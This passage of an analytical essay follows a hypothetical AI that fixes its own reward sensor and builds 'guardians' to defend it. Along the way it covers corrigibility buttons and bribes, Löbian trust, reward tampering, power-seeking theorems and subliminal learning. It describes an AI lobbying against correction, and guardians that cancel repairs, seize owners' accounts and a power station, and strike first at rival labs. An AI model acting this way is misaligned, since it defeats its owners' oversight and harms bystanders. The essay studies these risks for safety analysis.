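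The paper also offers a partial remedy for resistance to correction. Its simulated car-factory agent has a button that people press when they want the agent to stop making petrol cars. Without the remedy, the agent lobbies to delay the press. Holtman adds a term to the reward at the moment of pressing, equal to the reward the agent would have received if nobody had pressed the button, minus the reward it will receive afterwards. The agent then no longer gains or loses from the timing, so it stops lobbying. A core could build a guardian with such a button, but the button would help only if the core were alert enough to notice that something had gone wrong.

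A bribe can lead the agent to undo the remedy. Holtman imagines a creature, the Bribal Cat, that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correcting term. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and its successor goes back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the agent holds out until the offer passes 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that too high a penalty would make the agent put a lot of resources into elaborate defences against unlikely events, such as a giant meteorite strike. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail. Anyone who threatened to alter its reward function unless it handed over two cars would get them, even if the threat was not very credible.

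### The Löbian obstacle

So far we have assumed that the core knows what kind of guardian it is building. In practice it would have to check, and the strictest check is a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, that a theorem of mathematical logic is an obstacle to such proofs. An agent "tiles" if it can approve building a similar agent, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor. A forum encyclopedia entry, *Tiling Agents*, describes trust here as being able to prove that whatever a later agent concludes will be true.

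Suppose the core uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe for the sensor. It wants to build a guardian that is its equal, one that also uses T and also acts only on proof. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. Building the guardian is itself an action, so the core must first prove that everything the guardian does will be safe.
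2. The core cannot go through the guardian's future actions one by one. It is building the guardian to deal with situations that it has not worked through.
3. It does know that the guardian will take an action X only after finding a proof in T that X is safe.
4. To finish its own proof, the core needs to get from "T proves that X is safe" to "X is safe".

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out the last step in general, even though the core already relies on T. The theorem shows that T can prove the sentence "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can already prove S. If S is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to a claim that T is consistent, and Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The core would therefore have to prove in advance that each of the guardian's possible actions is safe, and then it would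 hardly need the guardian's judgement.

The core can still trust a guardian that reasons in a weaker formal system than its own. If the core has an extra axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a guardian that uses plain T. But this guardian lacks the extra axiom, so it can approve only a successor weaker than itself. A core that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can start a series of ten generations of guardians. The last guardian can't build anything that it trusts to act on its own judgement.

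One reader of the 2013 paper suggested a simple fix in which each agent refuses to build a successor that lacks the same restrictions. The core could adopt that rule, but it would then be building a guardian because the guardian follows the right procedure, without the proof it had wanted that the procedure leads to safe actions. The reader also wondered whether the rule would stop later generations from ever improving their logic.

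Trusting a successor too easily creates a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent that can prove its successor will do a job has no need to do it now. If the successor reasons the same way, each agent leaves the job to the next and none of them does it. A line of guardians with this flaw could put off repairing a backup generator forever.

Later researchers have mostly looked for something weaker than proof. *Vingean Reflection*, from 2015, is about how to reason reliably about a system too clever for its maker to predict in detail. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, describes an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future probabilities. This improves on a reasoner that cannot endorse itself, but trusting its own later beliefs does not guarantee what a separate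 machine will do. Researchers still work on the problem. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later research agenda on tiling agents, thought it important for AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but for less extreme aims preferred to assume a "fixed meta level", in which the AI can become very powerful while its basic way of learning stays the same.

A real core would probably not demand proof. People build bridges and hire guards on good evidence, and a core that thought a guardian 99 per cent likely to be sound might well go ahead. Proof becomes more important as the number of decisions grows. In an older forum exchange, one participant argued that a simulated human brain could not safely make a billion changes to itself by ordinary human reasoning. Even a one-in-a-million chance of error per change would mean about a thousand errors. A core that builds one guardian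 and forbids it to build others faces a much milder version of this problem.

### Whether the core would decline to build one

Salib goes further and argues that an AI that cannot check what it builds may prefer not to build it. The usual arguments for fearing a more capable AI do not depend on who creates it. A capable system can have any goal, most goals make survival and resources useful, and nobody knows how to instil a chosen goal reliably. An AI that understands this has the same reason to fear a stronger AI as people do. The new system might even expect its maker to try to stop it, and attack first.

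Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: building better AI, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning what it builds. Recognising the danger looks easiest, since most people can follow the argument, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore expects AIs to recognise the danger first and to learn to build better AI before they can align it. AIs in that position would want to pause. The paper, first posted in May 2023, predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AIs get what they want.

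A core could be in this position, able to build a powerful guardian but unable to tell what the guardian would want. But Salib's argument that alignment between AIs is hard relies partly on an AI's learned goals differing from the objective that trained it. Those goals are spread across billions of parameters, and an AI might be no better than people at reading them, in which case it could not specify them for a successor. A reward-seeking core wants something close to the reward signal itself, so it can point to the sensor. Salib thinks such systems are less likely to arise, because developers discard AIs that show signs of wireheading early in training. If one does arise, it can specify its goal more easily than the AI in Salib's main argument, although it still cannot look inside the guardian to see what training produced.

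In a related objection, one reader of a forum version of the paper argued that the barrier is lowest for the most alarming AIs, since an AI with a simple goal can more easily make sure that its successor shares it. Another doubted that simplicity helps much, arguing that the hard part is getting any chosen goal into another mind. Neither had evidence for how the difficulty varies with the goal. The core's case partly supports both readers, since its goal would be easy to state but hard to instill in another system.

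Several others pointed out that an AI can become more powerful without creating a rival mind. It can buy faster processors, run more copies of itself or train many narrow AIs to carry out tasks for it. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk of creating a rival, but doubted that an AI could be certain which ones, and thought the safer ones less likely to transform its abilities. The objection is still a serious one in the core's case, because a guardian does not have to be more intelligent than the core. A hundred narrow programs that each watch one cable may provide most of the protection it needs. They would be least adequate against determined and inventive opponents, which are the ones the core most needs help with.

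How reliable a guardian must be also depends on the AI's alternatives. One commenter would risk creating a much more capable child with roughly similar values if the only alternative was destruction. A core that expects the owners to find the fixed sensor next week is in a similar position, so it can accept a less reliable guardian. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for a core that has little need for a guardian.

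Some AIs may not consider the danger. One commenter noted that people are building stronger AI despite the warnings, and that an AI might do the same. Another suggested that the first AIs to improve themselves could be those that do not care about keeping their values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reportedly used the term "competence gap" for an AI that can improve itself before it can handle the risks of doing so. Developers can also make the decision for an AI. Current models already help to build their successors because their developers have them do it, whatever the models might prefer. This weakens Salib's forecast about AI progress, but it matters less for a core that has escaped its developers and can decide for itself.

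### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have faced a version of this problem for as long as they have had armies. A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. This is an analogy from human governments, not evidence about AI, but it is useful because McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, work out when the dilemma actually constrains rulers, and their answer differs from the traditional one.

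McMahon and Slantchev argue that a dangerous outside enemy can keep a general loyal. They dispute the traditional view that a greater outside threat raises the risk of a coup because it calls for a stronger army. A coup does not remove the threat, so a general who seizes power has to defeat the ruler's guards and then the enemy as well. When soldiers overthrew the government of Mali in March 2012, the country still had a Tuareg rebellion to deal with.

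In their model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how much to spend on the army. Let S be the army's strength (the general's competence times the army's resources) and T the strength of the outside threat. The army defeats the threat with probability S/(S + T). The ruler's own guards have strength 1, so a coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1). A general who ends up in power gets 1, a loyal general whose side survives gets a smaller benefit b, a defeated general gets 0, and attempting a coup costs c. The general's two options are then worth:

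- loyalty: b × S/(S + T)
- a coup: S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

A general who is loyal when the threat is large may rebel when it shrinks, even if the army is no stronger. The paper's plots use b = 0.25 and c = 0.3. With those values and an army of strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10 when the threat is 4, so the general stays loyal. When the threat is 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so the general rebels against the ruler.

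If the ruler knows the size of the threat, no coups occur in the model. The ruler appoints the most competent general available and limits the danger through the budget. With the figures from the plots, a ruler who faces a threat of 4 can fund the full strength of 4. One who faces a threat of 1 would like a strength of 3 but has to stop at about 2.2 to keep the general loyal.

The ruler faces this dilemma when only the general knows how serious the threat is. A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is small provides an army of 2.2. That army stays loyal whether the threat is small or large, but if the threat is 4, it has only about a 35 per cent chance of winning, compared with 50 per cent for the stronger army. A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is large provides a stronger army, and suffers a coup if the threat is small. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that coups should be most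 likely after a long peace, when little has happened to bring the ruler's and the general's estimates of the threat together, and least likely in a long war. They cite studies that found fewer coups during wars and crises, though those studies explain the pattern in other ways.

A core that sits still while its guardians watch the outside world is in the position of the badly informed ruler, because it relies on their reports to know how many people are still looking for the sensor. A guardian that needs the core's help against those people has a reason to keep the core in place, but that reason weakens as the danger passes. The model's main safeguard, the ruler's control of the army's budget, may also be missing, because a guardian might be able to earn or take resources for itself.

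In another respect the core could be better off than a ruler. The model assumes that every general would like to rule (b + c < 1). A guardian that wanted only what the core wants would already have everything it could gain from a coup, so its b would be 1 and it would stay loyal at any strength and under any threat. A badly worded goal lowers b. The guardian that could protect the sensor more easily with the core switched off would gain from removing the core, even though it has no wish to rule.

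Soldiers can also betray a government by standing aside while someone else overthrows it, an option the model leaves out. A guardian could do the same if it expected to get what it wants under the new arrangement. The guardian that learned to care about the server-room door, for example, would not object to a technician who repaired the sensor and left the door locked.

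## How guarding a reward leads to removing threats and gathering resources

A guardian that stays loyal to the core could still do great harm to everyone else. Its goal is to keep the sensor's reading at 1, and it has to decide how much protection is enough. An argument by Cohen and colleagues implies that no amount is enough for a very capable agent that plans far ahead. Their agent protects its own reward, but much of the reasoning also applies to a guardian.

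### The box and the camera

The argument starts from the very generous assumption that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it must learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

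Two models of the reward fit everything the agent has seen. In the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box. In the "proximal" model, reward equals the number the camera records. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so it will discard the distal model and try to control what the camera records.

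The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. When an advanced agent is unsure about something, it can probably judge whether finding out is worth the cost, and it acts rationally on that judgement.
3. An advanced agent is not likely to have a large built-in bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
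4. An experiment that distinguishes the two models costs little, according to both of them.
5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

Michael Cohen defended these in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. To support the first, he imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend its early attempts working out what raises the score. He uses the same example to answer Alex Turner's view that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. An agent that must learn during play what counts as success is already treating the score as evidence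 about its goal. This reply works for agents that keep learning what to aim for, but it is weaker for a system whose habits are fixed after training.

Some agents violate the assumptions. A program that only plays chess would never give the proximal model significant weight, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess games. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may not find the experiment worthwhile, because it uses up a large share of the time that matters to the agent. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and considers that a reason to think it could be safe.

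As a simple fix, one of the podcast's hosts suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the agent could then believe that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "does not count" button. That belief also fits all the data but is a little more complicated, and Cohen thought it worth studying whether designers could add enough such complications to make an agent ignore the proximal model.

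Once the agent has settled on the camera, it has to keep the camera safe. Cohen and Hutter wrote in an article on The Decoder that more energy can always reduce the risk of damage from "asteroids, cosmic rays, or meddling humans". When the podcast host proposed that the agent might seal off its surroundings, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. If the agent can cut its chance of losing the reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it will. People see using energy as a drawback, but the agent does not unless someone has found a way to build that in. Cohen describes the result in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* as an "ever-more-secure fortress" around the agent's sensors. People also need energy, for example to grow food, and an agent that could outcompete them for it would leave them none.

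The conclusion that people would lose everything depends heavily on the fifth and sixth assumptions, which concern what the agent can do. The fifth is that we can presume an achievement is possible when nobody can see why it shouldn't be. That may be reasonable for an agent far more capable than any person, but we can learn little from it about a system only slightly more capable. Cohen agrees that the argument probably fails for weaker agents. An agent that cannot take over gets switched off as soon as it does something that looks bad, so it has good reason to behave.

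### What changes when a guardian does the reasoning

Unlike the agent with the camera, a guardian with an outward goal doesn't have to discover what its reward depends on, because the core has told it which sensor to protect. The argument therefore no longer has to assume that the agent forms hypotheses, can experiment with little loss and has no bias towards the distal model. It still assumes that the guardian plans rationally over a long period and is powerful enough to act on its plans. It must also assume that the core managed to give the guardian the intended goal.

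If the core trained the guardian with points, the puzzle of the box and the camera would arise again, and the guardian might defend the record of its points instead of the sensor.

Asked in the interview whether comparably capable AIs could keep each other in check, Cohen imagined a single guardian serving several agents. A very advanced agent, overseen by less advanced ones, offers to run code that creates a helper, which will take over the world and make sure all the agents get maximal reward forever. Cohen sees no reason for the overseers to refuse. But they would need to trust the helper, and that would be as hard for them as it is for the core to trust what it builds. If they did accept, the helper would do all the expanding and the agents could sit still.

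Delegation also removes one source of caution. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent already almost certain of its reward has less reason to do things nobody has done before, such as taking apart its own computer, because it could lose everything if it made a mistake. A core that had to expand without delegating might hold back for this reason. But if a guardian far away attempts something risky and fails, the core loses only the guardian, provided nobody traces the attempt back to the core.

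### From watching a sensor to holding territory

The following sequence is an illustration, set in the building where the core has fixed the temperature sensor at 1.

The guardian reads the maintenance schedule and the owners' email, learns that a technician will inspect the sensor on Tuesday, and cancels the appointment. The owners book another, so the guardian locks the technician's company out of the building's systems. The owners could hire a different company, and the guardian can prevent that only by interfering with the owners, perhaps by taking control of their accounts. At each stage, disabling whoever might send the next visitor takes less effort than continuing to turn visitors away.

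People who pose no threat today may become dangerous later. Suppose the guardian has a 1 per cent chance of losing a fight with a nearby AI laboratory now, and would have a 10 per cent chance in ten years, when the laboratory has better systems. Striking now carries a 1 per cent risk of losing, while waiting carries a 10 per cent risk multiplied by the chance that a fight ever happens. A guardian that cares about the long term should therefore strike now if it thinks the chance of an eventual fight is more than one in ten, even if the laboratory has no interest in the sensor.

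The guardian also needs supplies, such as electricity. It might take over a small power station, which in turn needs fuel and spare parts. Each new holding has to be guarded, and guarding it may require further holdings. If each one requires r more on average, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The guardian ends up with two holdings if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the chain continues until there is nothing left to take. Solar panels on the roof would keep r low for a long time. A guardian that needs new computer chips would have a much higher r, because chip factories depend on suppliers all over the world.

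In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described how an AI with an apparently modest goal can turn most of the available resources into infrastructure for that goal, at humanity's expense. He called this "infrastructure profusion". According to a summary of the book by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, one of his examples is an AI that maximises its future reward signal but gives less weight to later reward. It seizes the signal, sets it to full strength and then takes control of all available resources to keep it there. Discounting later reward weakens the motive to take those resources, and a steep enough discount would remove it, but Bostrom evidently did not expect discounting alone to prevent the problem.

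*Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, recounts another of his examples, in which the AI has no reward signal. Its only goal is to make ten paperclips, and it keeps checking that there really are ten, much like Salib's room-cleaning AI. The guardian in the building has a harder job than this AI, because someone could repair the sensor later, while finished paperclips stay finished.

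The same post quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that a machine can be very clever without any wish to dominate. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone produces ambition, but the guardian in the illustration has no wish to dominate and takes over a power station because the sensor needs electricity.

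### When other people see defence as attack

Governments often face a problem that political scientists call the security dilemma. One state strengthens its army because it feels unsafe. Its neighbours cannot be sure the army is only for defence, so they strengthen theirs, and the first state now has more to fear. The problem is worse when the same weapons can be used for defence and attack, and when striking first gives an advantage.

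Both conditions would probably hold for a guardian. Its defensive measures include reading email, taking over accounts and controlling a power supply, which an intruder planning an attack would also do. If the owners discover these measures, they will call in security specialists, who are far more dangerous to the guardian than the technician was. The guardian would then record a higher hazard rate and conclude that it needs more protection.

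Some of this conflict is real rather than a misunderstanding, since the owners want to repair the sensor and the guardian wants to stop them. The dilemma matters more for bystanders such as the managers of the power station, who had never heard of the sensor and became the guardian's enemies only when it took control of their station. The guardian's defense against possible interference therefore creates new opponents who will certainly interfere.

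Cohen is more optimistic about relations between the AIs. Cohen told Hear This Idea that if two equally powerful agents couldn't defeat each other, they would cooperate to secure both of their rewards and leave people out. Most of what they need, such as a system for deflecting comets, protects both of them. Each wants its own signal at maximum and gains nothing from lowering the other's. But states also often have compatible aims and still arm against each other, because they can't verify each other's intentions. Cohen's prediction seems to require agents that are good at proving their intentions, or a fight so damaging to both that neither would start one.

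A host then asked about building two agents with opposite goals, so that one works to stop the other from succeeding. Cohen thought this would be very unstable. For instance, if both agents have to act through people, one would gain a huge advantage by persuading those people that the other means them harm.

### How large a guard force should be

A larger force of guardians offers more protection from outsiders, but it also contains more guardians that could fail or turn on the core. The next illustration uses invented numbers to show how the core might balance these risks. For a force of G guardians, let the hazard rate be:

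h = a/G + bG

Suppose outsiders would have a 0.001 chance per year (a) of getting past a single guardian, and any one guardian has a 0.0000001 chance per year (b) of causing the loss itself, by mistake or betrayal.

| Guardians | Hazard from outsiders | Hazard from guardians | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 |

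The best size for the force is the square root of a/b, which is 100. The hazard rate is then 0.00002, or one chance in 50,000 each year. Beyond that size, each new guardian adds more danger than it removes, so a core that distrusts its guardians has a reason to stop expanding. More trustworthy guardians weaken that reason. If b fell to a hundredth of its value, the best size would rise to 1,000. If b is zero, the hazard rate keeps falling as the force grows, and only the resources needed for more guardians can stop the expansion.

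The size of the force depends greatly on who decides it. The core accounts for the risk that its guardians will betray it, so it stops at 100. A guardian that is sure of its own loyalty, and of the loyalty of the copies it makes, will set b at zero and find no reason to stop. If a core sits still and leaves such decisions to its guardians, its caution no longer limits them, and they would hold back only if they distrusted each other.

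The formula treats a as fixed, but the security dilemma suggests it would rise as the force grew. If alarm among outsiders raises it to a + cG², with c = 0.0000003, the best size falls to 50, and the hazard rate there is 0.00004, twice what it was. A guardian that understands how it looks to other people should therefore stay smaller and less conspicuous. It would still want to grow if it could do so secretly, or if it expected to become strong enough that their alarm no longer mattered.

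### Falling returns

When b is zero, each additional guardian reduces the yearly hazard by less than the previous one did. Doubling the force from 100 to 200 reduces it by 0.000005, while doubling it from a million to two million reduces it by only 0.0000000005. It might seem that the guardian would soon stop adding to the force.

How much a guardian gains from enlarging its force depends on how far ahead it plans. With a steady hazard rate h, the reward lasts 1/h years on average, which is G/a when b is zero. In that case, a force of 100 would hold the sensor for 100,000 years on average, and a force of 200 for 200,000 years. Each added guardian extends this by another thousand years, however many there already are, so the returns do not fall for a guardian that values all future years equally. But if the guardian values only the next century, doubling the force from 100 to 200 gains it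 about nine days of reward, and any further doubling gains less.

The core's reward stays at 1 no matter how much fuel or other resources the guardians use. Their resource use matters only because they could have put the same resources into a better defence, or because a project that uses a lot of resources attracts attention. A core with even a weak interest in something else would weigh the extra protection against what it was giving up, and would stop much sooner.

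The formula also assumes that extra guardians always help, but they may do nothing against some threats. If the sensor has a fixed chance of failing because of a flaw that no guardian knows about, adding guardians cannot bring the hazard rate below that chance. The guardian might then study the sensor more closely, which also takes resources but far less territory.

### Whether a limited task would stop the guardian

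The argument for endless expansion applies to a guardian that has to make the reading as secure as possible. The core could instead tell the guardian to stop once the hazard rate is below one in 10,000 a year. Bostrom considered a similar remedy, which lets an AI stop once it is, say, 95 per cent certain of success. According to the IEET summary, he replied that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95 per cent in a way that people would find sensible. It could build an enormous fortress and then stop. This reply shows that a limited goal permits expansion, which is a much weaker claim than that it leads to expansion. A guardian that can meet its threshold with ten guardians has no particular reason to build a million.

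In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, readers proposed other limits, such as a fixed energy budget or a boundary the AI may not cross. One suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The reader argued that if an AI cannot understand the second half of that instruction, there is no reason to think it could understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is a fair point about understanding, but getting an AI to act on an instruction is a separate problem from getting it to understand one.

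Two other readers disagreed about whether any real mind would maximise a single quantity. One pointed out that people settle for good-enough answers and move on to the next problem, and expected well-designed machines to do the same. The other replied that natural selection made human minds messy, but that someone who writes a mind from scratch can give it a single goal. Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing their goals by hand, so the first reader's picture may be closer to the guardians that a core could make by similar methods.

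A core that fears betrayal may still prefer guardians with limited tasks, but threats can continue after those tasks end. A limited guardian is enough if the owners lose interest in the sensor. If they keep finding new ways to interfere with it, the core has to extend the task each time the guardian falls short, and many small extensions could lead to the same expansion as an unlimited goal.

### Thorstad's criticism

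Several mathematical results appear to show that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, but the philosopher David Thorstad thinks they show much less. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of arrest. The money would help with many goals, but other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter.

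One model Thorstad criticizes is a 2015 toy universe by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which is divided into regions full of bits. The agent can destroy the order in one region to gain energy, then spend that energy to improve another. It does so whenever the exchange raises its total score, so it takes energy from any region it doesn't care about. Thorstad accepts this result but finds it unsurprising, comparing the agent to a coffee drinker who cares little about the beans. The model does not explain why an AI would be indifferent to the region where people live. Human designers choose what the agent values, and they could give that region a high weight.

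This answer is much less reassuring in the case of guardians, because the core designs them. The core wants a reading of 1 and has no reason to make its guardians care about people. The guarding argument starts with one goal and a designer that has no reason to soften it, so it does not have to claim that most possible goals lead to power-seeking.

Other parts of Thorstad's criticism apply more strongly. Thorstad objects that the theorems describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against doing so, and the guardian in the formula for h is such an agent. A real guardian might be an existing language model that the core has recruited, and Thorstad cites evidence that such models can already reproduce many human moral judgements. A model that also acted on those judgements might cancel a technician's visit but refuse to cut off a hospital's electricity.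 The core could try to train such scruples away, but it might fail. Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing power from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. The formula shows that a larger force is somewhat safer when b is zero, but only a guardian with a very long horizon and no competing aims would see that small advantage as a reason to take everything.

Thorstad also discusses a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which implies that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better to avoid shutdown. The theorem relies on counting states. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, while staying on leads to many states, one of which is probably better. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would go to Dreamland. So either the theorem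 is weak evidence about how real agents would value shutdown, or developers could solve the problem by telling their AIs about Dreamland.

A core whose reading is fixed at 1 has more or less entered the Dreamland of Thorstad's model. Nothing outside can end the dream in that model, but the core runs on a computer that somebody could unplug, so it has a use for guardians.

### Guarding a sleeping civilisation

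Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) consider a similar problem on a much larger scale in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are "aestivating", which means sleeping through a hot season. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so computation can take less energy as the universe cools. A civilisation that waited long enough could perform up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy.

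Sandberg and colleagues propose that a civilisation first expands to gather enough raw material, then goes to sleep. While asleep, it must still hold its territory against other mature civilisations, and the authors concede that their hypothesis fails if this territory cannot be reliably protected. It must also deal with young civilisations that arise inside its borders, either by limiting their technology or by bringing them into its own system. And it may want to prevent natural waste, for example by stopping the formation of very heavy stars that would collapse into black holes.

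Even on this scale, some protection would not be worth the resources it takes. The authors consider wrapping a galaxy in a graphene balloon to catch escaping gas. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million suns and save only about ten times its own weight, and getting enough carbon to build it would mean mining stars or gas with the mass of hundreds of millions of suns. Steering a galaxy away from a collision could use up practically all of its ordinary matter. A civilisation that plans trillions of years ahead would therefore accept some losses, and a guardian might too.

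Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel reject the physics behind the long sleep in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They point out that the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, which can absorb the disorder that computing creates, so a computer does not have to release its waste heat into the cold background of space. Waiting does not improve the rate at which these objects absorb disorder. A civilisation therefore has no reason to sleep until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. The cooling of the universe also gives it a reason to seize matter that looks useless, because it can build containers from that matter and trap background radiation inside them.

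On both accounts, a civilisation goes quiet only after it has expanded, and Bennett and colleagues require far more expansion than the original proposal. They add that their reasoning covers any activity that uses up order in the physical world, not only computation. Guarding a reward is such an activity because parts wear out, memories develop errors, and every repair takes energy. A guardian whose goal was to keep the sensor reading 1 for as long as physics allows would eventually value every source of energy within reach, even if it had no enemies.

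An obvious weakness of the comparison is that these civilisations want as much computation as possible, while the core's goal is to keep a single number where it is. A sensor and one computer need very little power, so a few power stations and a large stock of spare parts might keep them running for a thousand years. Any reason to take more would have to come from people's attempts to interfere.

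## How the guardians' goals could change over copies and generations

A guardian that has to keep the sensor at 1 for a thousand years will need copies and replacements, and the goal could change from one to the next. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent never installs a program that would act worse by the agent's current goal, but their proof covers only changes that the agent chooses and fully understands. Faults in the goal the core first gave the guardian are a separate problem.

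Drift is a change in a system's goals, or in what it thinks they require, after the system is built. It could happen in four ways. A copy might contain an error. A guardian might face a situation where its old goal seems to require something new. Guardians that multiply quickly might outnumber the others. One guardian might persuade the others to adopt a different goal.

### Errors in copying

Suppose, using invented figures, that each copy of a guardian has a one-in-a-million chance that its goal changes without anyone noticing. If the guardians make ten million copies of one original, about ten copies on average will have altered goals, and the chance that every copy is correct is about 1 in 22,000.

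A simple form of error correction nearly removes the problem. The guardians keep three independent copies of the goal, and each new guardian adopts the version that at least two copies share. This majority vote fails only if two of the three copies have changed, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Over ten million new guardians, the expected number with an altered goal falls from ten to about 0.00003. With five copies, it would fall to one in ten billion.

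These figures depend on the copies failing independently. A bug in the copying program, or an intruder with access to all three copies, could change them all in the same way. If such a shared failure happened once in a billion times, the expected number of altered guardians would be 0.01, more than 300 times the figure for independent errors. Extra copies on the same machine would then do very little to prevent changes, and the guardians would need different machines and different copying programs.

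It also matters which guardian serves as the original. Suppose there is no voting and every guardian copies itself once per round, so the force doubles each time. It reaches ten million after about 23 rounds, and a typical guardian then has 11 or 12 copying steps in its ancestry. The expected number of altered guardians is now more than a hundred, because each error passes to all the descendants of the guardian where it occurred. Most runs would produce fewer than that, but an error in the first few rounds would alter a large part of the force.

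### The case for very long stability

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could competently pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and newcomers bring different ideas, but digital minds don't have to die. Copies in many places can survive a local disaster, error correction can keep them exact, and an institution that suspects its AIs' goals have drifted can restart an earlier version.

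A neural network has no separate file for its goals. They are probably spread over the same parameters as its knowledge, so they could shift whenever it learns something. But the guardians can preserve the whole program, not just a statement of its goal. Centuries later, they can start a fresh copy and ask it to judge what its more experienced descendants propose to do.

Error correction is a strong defense against accidental changes to the stored goal or program, such as copying errors, and a core that planned far ahead would probably use it. It doesn't prevent a copy from misinterpreting the goal, because an identical program can still reach a bad conclusion about a world it has never seen.

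### Successors trained on a predecessor's output

The guardians might also train a successor on the output of an older guardian, as developers now often train one language model on text from another. Error correction doesn't apply here because the successor is not a copy. Researchers have found that a model can still inherit traits this way, even from data that seems unrelated to those traits, which they call "subliminal learning".

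*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed such a trait through ten generations. The researchers used 90 examples to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls. The model then continued 30,000 sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained words. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, had it produce new sequences, and repeated the process. Only the first model in each line was trained on the owl examples.

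When the researchers asked the models to choose an animal, the first models mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent after one generation, then by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation, reaching 21.1 per cent after ten. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates come from three lines of models, two of which the researchers chose because a large share of their output passed the filter.

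A model could also carry the trait without showing it in its behaviour. When the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its measured internal activity was still shifted towards the owl-loving original on every question. A guardian that tested its successors only by watching their behaviour could miss such a trait.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect to be fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small added adapter, whose size depends on a number called the rank. In one test, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22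 per cent at rank 256. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the standing instructions. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network instead of an adapter.

Liking owls is also very different from having a goal and planning to achieve it. In the experiments, a trait sometimes passed to a successor even after the data was filtered, but it weakened. If a core relied on this kind of training to hand down its guardians' goal, the goal might fade.

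### The same goal in a new situation

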